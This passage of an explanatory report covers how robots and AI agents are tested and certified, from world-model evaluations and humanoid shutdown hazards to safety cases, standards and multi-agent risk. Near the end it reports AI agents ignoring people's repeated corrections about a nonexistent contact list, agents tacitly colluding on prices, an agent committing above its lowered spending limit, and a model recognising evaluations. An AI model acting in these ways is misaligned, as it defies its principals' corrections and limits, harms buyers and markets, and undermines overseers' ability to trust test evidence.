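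Testing a robot in scenes generated by a world model can also reveal dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In generated scenes, the robot touched a person's hand after the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and closed a laptop with scissors on it. It did the same when researchers recreated the scenes with real props. These examples show that the technique can find real failures, but they don't show how many it misses.

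### Good rankings and wrong failure rates

Later world models have matched real rankings very closely. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight robot models in 4,186 generated videos. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The comparison took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end chip. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), another world model reached a correlation of 0.983 for six robot models. That test was easier because the world model received the movements each robot had made in reality, so the robots never had to react to generated images.

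A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right. Suppose four robots succeed 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and a world model predicts 45%, 40%, 35% and 30%. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, but the best robot's predicted failure rate is 55% instead of 10%. The predictions would help a developer choose between the robots, but they wouldn't help a safety engineer decide whether any of them is good enough.

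Veo's predicted success rates were too low, while those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high. Jeon and colleagues' system awards 0 to 5 points for progress instead of predicting success rates, partly because an object may vanish from the video through no fault of the robot. When they counted only success or failure, the rank correlation with the leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

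*DreamTrue* (2026) reports one of the better results for success rates. Its world model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. This is progress, but an error of 7 points is still 70 times the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that the factory in the earlier example could accept.

The rankings may also be less reliable for new robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that agreement depends on which robot models the researchers test, and that a simulator tuned on familiar ones may misrank one that behaves differently. Ranking is also harder when robots perform similarly, as when a developer wants to know whether this week's version is slightly safer than last week's.

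### World models that expect success

Much of the video used to train world models shows robots succeeding, so a world model may learn that a hand reaching for a cup ends up holding it, even if the grip is too weak. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this by altering the movements in successful recordings, for example by making the robot let go too early. They ran each altered version to see whether it failed, then had a world model predict the outcome. On one set of simulated tasks, a published world model rated 79% of 484 failures as likely successes.

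The researchers then trained it further on altered movements, both those that failed and those that still succeeded. This reduced the figure to 30% (38% on average when they repeated the training several times). But it wrongly predicted failure for 38% of real successes, compared with 31% for a version given the same amount of extra training without the altered movements. In tests with a physical arm, a world model given extra training only on successful demonstrations predicted something closer to a success than a failure in 27 of 30 failed attempts. When the extra training included altered movements, this fell to 10 of 30.

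A pessimistic world model can be just as uninformative. On another set of tasks, the original model rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also predicted failure for nearly all the successes. Testers therefore need to measure both kinds of error.

A world model may correctly predict that a robot will fail but be wrong about how. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks. It divided failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The predicted frequencies of these errors were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, depending on the world model. An engineer who relied on these predictions might try to improve the robot's planning when the problem was its grip.

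Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a robot's success rate. In 95.2% of cases, the world models underestimated how much the success rate changed. This figure doesn't apply to changes in general, because the researchers chose ones with large effects. But safety testers most need to know about these changes, because they show the limits of the conditions a robot can handle.

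A small number of paired real trials can correct a world model's average, as Badithela and colleagues showed for other simulators. But the correction wouldn't show at which basket positions the robot starts to fail.

### When switching off is dangerous

Because a humanoid has to keep balancing, cutting its power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

The space this requires can be roughly estimated by treating the robot as a rigid pole 1.75 m tall that is leaning by 3° when it loses power. It hits the floor about 1.4 seconds later, with its top moving at about 7 m per second. A person walking at 1.6 m per second covers about 2.3 m in that time, so someone up to 4 m away when the power fails (2.3 m plus the robot's height) could walk into the place where the robot lands. The robot arm in the earlier example needed only 1.09 m. A real humanoid has joints and would crumple,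 which might make the fall slower or its direction harder to predict.

One solution is to put the robot in a stable position before anyone gets close. Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, has a design in which the robot kneels when a person approaches. Kneeling lowers the robot and, if its base is wide enough, lets it stay upright without power, so it can be switched off safely. In Simplex terms, the backup controller is the one that makes the robot kneel.

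But kneeling takes time. If it takes 2 seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 3.2 m, and a person running at 3 m per second covers 6 m. The robot has to detect people from at least that far away, which is difficult in a warehouse where someone can step out from behind a shelf. Kneeling also requires power, working leg joints and a functioning balance system, so it can't protect people from a robot whose battery has just failed or whose knee has broken.

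A company's description of such a feature explains how it is meant to work but doesn't establish how often it works. Showing that kneeling fails less than once in 1,000 times would again take about 3,000 successful attempts in a row, which is feasible because it would take 50 hours at one attempt a minute. Some attempts should be made while the robot is mid-step, carrying a heavy box or standing on a slippery floor, since a robot that kneels reliably while standing still may not do so in these situations. Separate tests, with dummies instead of people, would be needed to find out where the robot lands when it loses all power.

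Tests of task success can't replace these trials. Zhang and colleagues also ran 400 real trials in which a humanoid robot, the G1, had to sweep up trash and collect clothes. They sorted failures into two categories, which suits a study of world models, but dropping a shirt and falling over while reaching for it would presumably both count as execution errors.

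## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

Before a factory can use a robot like BERT 2, someone has to decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. In several industries, developers must present this evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. Railway and car standards now require safety cases too, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015).

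### A safety case for the table leg

The tests on BERT 2 provide enough material for a short example that follows the steps Hawkins applies to an insulin pump. It starts with the top claim, "BERT 2 is adequately safe for routine handovers of table legs."

Each term needs a definition. "BERT 2" means one version of the hardware and software, so the case doesn't cover a later update until someone revises the case. "Routine" means the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed, which is all that Webster and colleagues tested. "Adequately safe" could mean, as it does for Hawkins's pump, that the risk from every known hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, so the effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

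The top claim then divides into one sub-claim for each hazard.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't let go before the person is ready | Model checking found no early release in the corrected model | Nobody had measured how often the sensors wrongly report that a person is ready, so the model assumed they never do |
| The leg doesn't slip out of the robot's hand | It slipped in only 2 of 100 handovers with volunteers | The true rate could be as high as 7% |
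| The hand doesn't close too near the person | No failures in 100 simulations in which the person always activated the robot | 2 failures in 46 simulations in which the person acted at random |
| The hand moves slower than 250 mm per second near the person | It kept to the limit in all 90 handovers where this applied | In an earlier simulation, it hit the person at a higher speed |

Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge such an argument. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, like the two simulations in which the hand closed too near the person. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, because of the missing sensor data, the model checker's result is now weak evidence for the claim about early release, though the claim may still be true.

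As it stands, this case doesn't support its top claim. To support it, the engineers would have to fix the way the hand closes, run tests with people who touch the leg without taking its weight, and address the starting speed limit, which the robot broke in 20 of 98 handovers. A safety case is useful for finding such problems if the design can still change. Hawkins therefore recommends looking for challenges after each step of the argument, not once the system is finished.

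He also recommends keeping the argument about hazards separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as how accurately the laboratory measured distances. Mixing the two can make the document so long that readers lose track of the risks. A third part covers what the operator has to do, which for BERT 2 would include keeping untrained people away from the bench.

### Can a safety case justify anything?

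Deleting the right-hand column of the table would leave a tidy safety case, with evidence for every claim and no false statements. This is the main worry of Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. She writes that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe ..." and argues that people who set out to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is.

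Leveson's main example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Leveson says he blamed the accident mainly on the use of safety cases. But as Hawkins points out, Haddon-Cave also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. The review is therefore better evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general, although it shows that a careless one can be accepted.

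Leveson proposes requiring a search for hazards instead, and she developed a method for this called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts list a system's control actions and investigate how each could cause harm, even if every component works. For BERT 2, the action "let go" is dangerous if it comes too early, and failing to let go could be dangerous if the person is already pulling hard. When analysts applied STPA to a US missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, all the components were working as intended.

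This is impressive, but it comes from the method's developer and doesn't compare STPA with a good safety case. The two can also be used together, since STPA can supply the list of hazards that a safety case needs.

Leveson (2014) argued on a mailing list for safety engineers that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator. That seems too strong, since someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible and when to stop looking. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor to the list reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases. The contributor saw no systematic bias, though this is one person's impression.

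Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs reports research showing that this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to avoid. Independent review should help, because a reviewer who had no part in the design has less reason to defend it. The reviewer still needs access to the failed tests, since nobody can tell from the summary alone that they were left out.

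Some researchers also try to quantify the remaining doubt. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims about BERT 2. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be about 81% confident that all four are true (0.95⁴). If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the guaranteed minimum confidence is 80%, since four doubts of 5% add up to 20%. With 20 such sub-claims, the minimum falls to zero.

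*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a systematic way to calculate confidence in an argument, which also takes into account how the argument divides its claims. But the result of any such calculation depends on the initial figures, which are often someone's judgement. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that earlier methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

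*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) estimated numerical confidence in an argument that an AI model is unable to help with cyberattacks. The numbers were hard to produce, but estimating them could improve the argument.

### Robots in factories and homes

Many rules don't require developers to argue that their systems are safe. Leveson distinguishes rules that prescribe a product's features or a development process from rules that set a goal and let the developer decide how to reach it.

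The rules for industrial robots mostly prescribe features. ISO's *Robotics. Safety requirements* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, covers the robot itself, and ISO 10218-2 covers the workplace that an *integrator*, the company that installs the robot, builds around it. Together they specify, among other things, how the robot stops, how it limits its speed and how reliable its safety controls must be. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation distance discussed earlier.

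An inspector can check most of these features without knowing how the robot chooses its movements. A manufacturer can therefore use a learned controller if conventional safety controls limit its speed and force, as in the Simplex architecture. This approach helps less if a neural network also has to detect the person. If an update changes what the robot does, the integrator has to reconsider the risks of the whole workplace.

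ISO 10218 also assumes that a robot won't fall over when it loses power, but most humanoids would. Robots that have to balance were already in use when, according to BSI, the British standards body, no existing standard fully covered them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

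The planned solution is ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was a committee draft and still had to go through a wider consultation and a vote. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026. The standard will cover only industrial sites, so the same humanoid may need to meet different requirements in a shop or a hospital.

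China is working on many more standards. In August 2026 it proposed at least 100 for humanoids by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December it announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethics, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. These are still plans, so they don't yet settle what evidence a manufacturer will need.

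The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets safety goals for machines. A manufacturer who follows the officially recognised European standards can presume that the machine meets the goals those standards cover. If a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting people, the manufacturer can't certify it alone and must have an independent body assess it. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

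The wording is less clear about whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. Manufacturers have an incentive to say it doesn't, although a fixed network can misidentify a person just as badly as one that keeps learning.

The regulation also requires a machine to be able to keep a record of each new version of its safety software for five years after upload. Anyone who modifies a machine, physically or digitally, can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and the change creates a risk that needs new protective measures.

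### Driverless vehicles

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. It lists many topics that the developer's argument must cover, but it doesn't include a driving test with a pass mark. For learned perception, the developer must argue, among other things, that the training data suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. After release, the developer must track measurements that could prove the argument wrong, and revise the argument when the vehicle changes.

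US federal law has traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. The federal standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and airbags, and were written for vehicles with human drivers. Regulators therefore exercise much of their control over driving software after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. A recall may consist of a software update, which also needs testing.

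Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparisons, and it is harder to measure because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives and lets regulators act if a vehicle stops meeting the standard, so approval doesn't depend only on tests before release.

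The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine several kinds of evidence. Authorities check the manufacturer's safety argument, audit how the company manages safety, and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. Manufacturers who rely on simulations must show that the simulations are credible. UN Regulation 156 adds requirements for software updates, including a check on whether an update affects the vehicle's approval.

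The 2022 rules suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this directly. That would take 1,000 vehicles running day and night about 3.4 years. The authority has to decide before then, so it must rely on the argument that connects the available tests to the target.

### Aircraft software

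For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Aviation authorities instead accept evidence about how developers built and checked the system. The main software standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for the development process that are stricter for more critical software.

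Developers have to trace the code back to requirements and test it against them. For the most critical software, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. BERT 2's rule for letting go has three conditions, so this would take four tests. All three conditions are true in the first test, and a different one is false in each of the other three.

These tests would help verify the rule but not validate it, and Leveson argues that software-related accidents usually come from flawed requirements. DO-178C also doesn't produce a failure rate for the software. Confidence that careful development leads to safe flights comes partly from aviation's long experience with conventional software, and that experience may not carry over to neural networks.

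A neural network can run every line of its code on a single image, so testing every line reveals very little about the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning adds checks on the training data and the learning process. It covers only systems that stop learning before approval, so the version in flight is the one the developer tested. A retrained network is a new version and needs new evidence.

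Pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft from different manufacturers already share rules for dealing with one another. Most robots and AI agents don't.

### Hazards between certified products

Most of these frameworks certify a product or hold one company responsible for it. But the Waymo, the Cybercab and the Zoox that blocked a street in Austin belonged to three different companies. Each company could have a good safety case for its own car without having tested it with the other two cars.

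In a factory, the integrator can deal with this problem by assessing the machines together. Even there, evidence about individual machines may be available before the rules for combining them. For example, ISO is developing a separate standard for other industrial mobile robots. Its first part covers only the robots, and a later part will cover integration. Public streets have no integrator who could keep out a car that hasn't been tested with the others.

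The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has examined how to test groups of language-model agents. Its first report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that belong to one organisation. When a company hires someone, for example, a personnel agent may have to work with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up payroll.

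The company can test them in four stages:

1. Simple simulations show how the agents share tasks and resolve conflicts.
2. A sandbox, isolated from the company's real systems, adds realistic constraints.
3. A pilot handles a few real employees under close supervision.
4. The full system goes into use with continued monitoring.

Mistakes can do more harm at each later stage, so the company should move on only when the results are consistent with earlier ones. Even in a successful pilot, supervisors' repeated corrections may hide coordination failures that will appear when the supervision stops. Changing a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so earlier results may no longer apply.

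The tests need to run long enough for errors to spread. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent invented a list of contacts and another created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed and become corrupted. They all worked on recovering it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. A short test of any one agent would probably have missed this.

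Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulation and reality. If agents fail in 0.5% of simulated runs and the factor is 4, the company should expect failures in about 2% of real runs. Choosing the factor requires judgement, and the method doesn't work if no failures occur in simulation, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. Multiplying an upper limit on the simulated failure rate would be better. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%, which becomes 1.2% with the same factor.

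### When nobody controls the whole system

A company can't run these tests on agents it doesn't own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the department's summary, therefore covers two further situations. In *federated governance*, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, such as an online marketplace. In an *open environment*, agents may encounter unfamiliar agents with which they share no rules.

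Suppose a buyer's agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in a marketplace. The buyer first lets it spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't simply cancel the deal, because another company is now part of it. The marketplace could prevent this by requiring the agent to confirm its authority before it commits, or by allowing a cooling-off period.

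The buyer could have found that fault alone with a long enough test, but other failures depend on what the other side does. In another of the report's examples, sellers' agents learn that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices then settle above the competitive level, even though nobody told the agents to collude and they never exchanged messages. A seller can't test for this properly without knowing how the other agents respond.

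Reid and colleagues call this a *joint evaluation gap*. A seller can test its agent against imitations of its competitors' agents or against copies of its own, but the results depend on how closely these behave like the real agents. Copies are a particularly poor substitute if competitors use different models, since agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices.

To get better evidence, the marketplace could require every company to enter its agent in joint tests. The agents would interact over many rounds in a shared sandbox that records what happens, and all the companies would see the results. The department compares this kind of arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because they share a framework. Much of the equivalent framework for AI agents doesn't exist yet. Suppliers may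 use incompatible standards, and researchers are still developing methods for joint tests.

Robotaxi companies could adopt the same idea, although the report focuses on language-model agents. A city or regulator could require each company to send cars to a test track with a narrow street and parked cars on both sides. Companies would have to repeat the test after major software updates, since a change to one company's car could cause a standoff with another's.

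In an open environment, nobody can test all the agents together, because nobody knows which ones will turn up. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile. A company can restrict its agent to a few tools and a narrow task, or let it deal only with agents that can prove they follow a common standard. The first option gives the company a claim it can check alone, such as "the agent never spends more than $10,000, whatever other agents send it". Like the unconditional guarantees in ATL, this claim doesn't depend on anyone else behaving well, but the restrictions limit what the agent can achieve.

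When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. Some risk assessors were refusing to approve more autonomous agents because nobody could list everything the agents might do.

### International research priorities

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also treats interactions as a research priority. It gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. It recommends studying such failures with a mix of theory, simulation, deliberate attacks and field tests.

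The agenda also calls for research on how organisations respond to evidence of danger. A company that discovers worrying behaviour may act on it quickly or play it down, and a test of the AI system won't reveal which. Audits of how AI companies handle such evidence are still uncommon. A companion report recommends setting release criteria for agents in advance, continuing to reassess agents in use, and having independent evaluators check whether they meet the criteria.

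Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated, and concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. In a safety case, this weakens the evidence from any test the model might have recognised. Casper and Mindermann recommend making tests harder to distinguish from real use. That would be especially difficult in a joint sandbox that every participant knows is a test.

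Joint testing is also difficult because companies may not want competitors to study their agents. An independent evaluator could run the agents together without giving any company access to another's code. But the companies would still have to agree on what counts as a failure, and on which company must change its agent when two agents that passed separately fail together.
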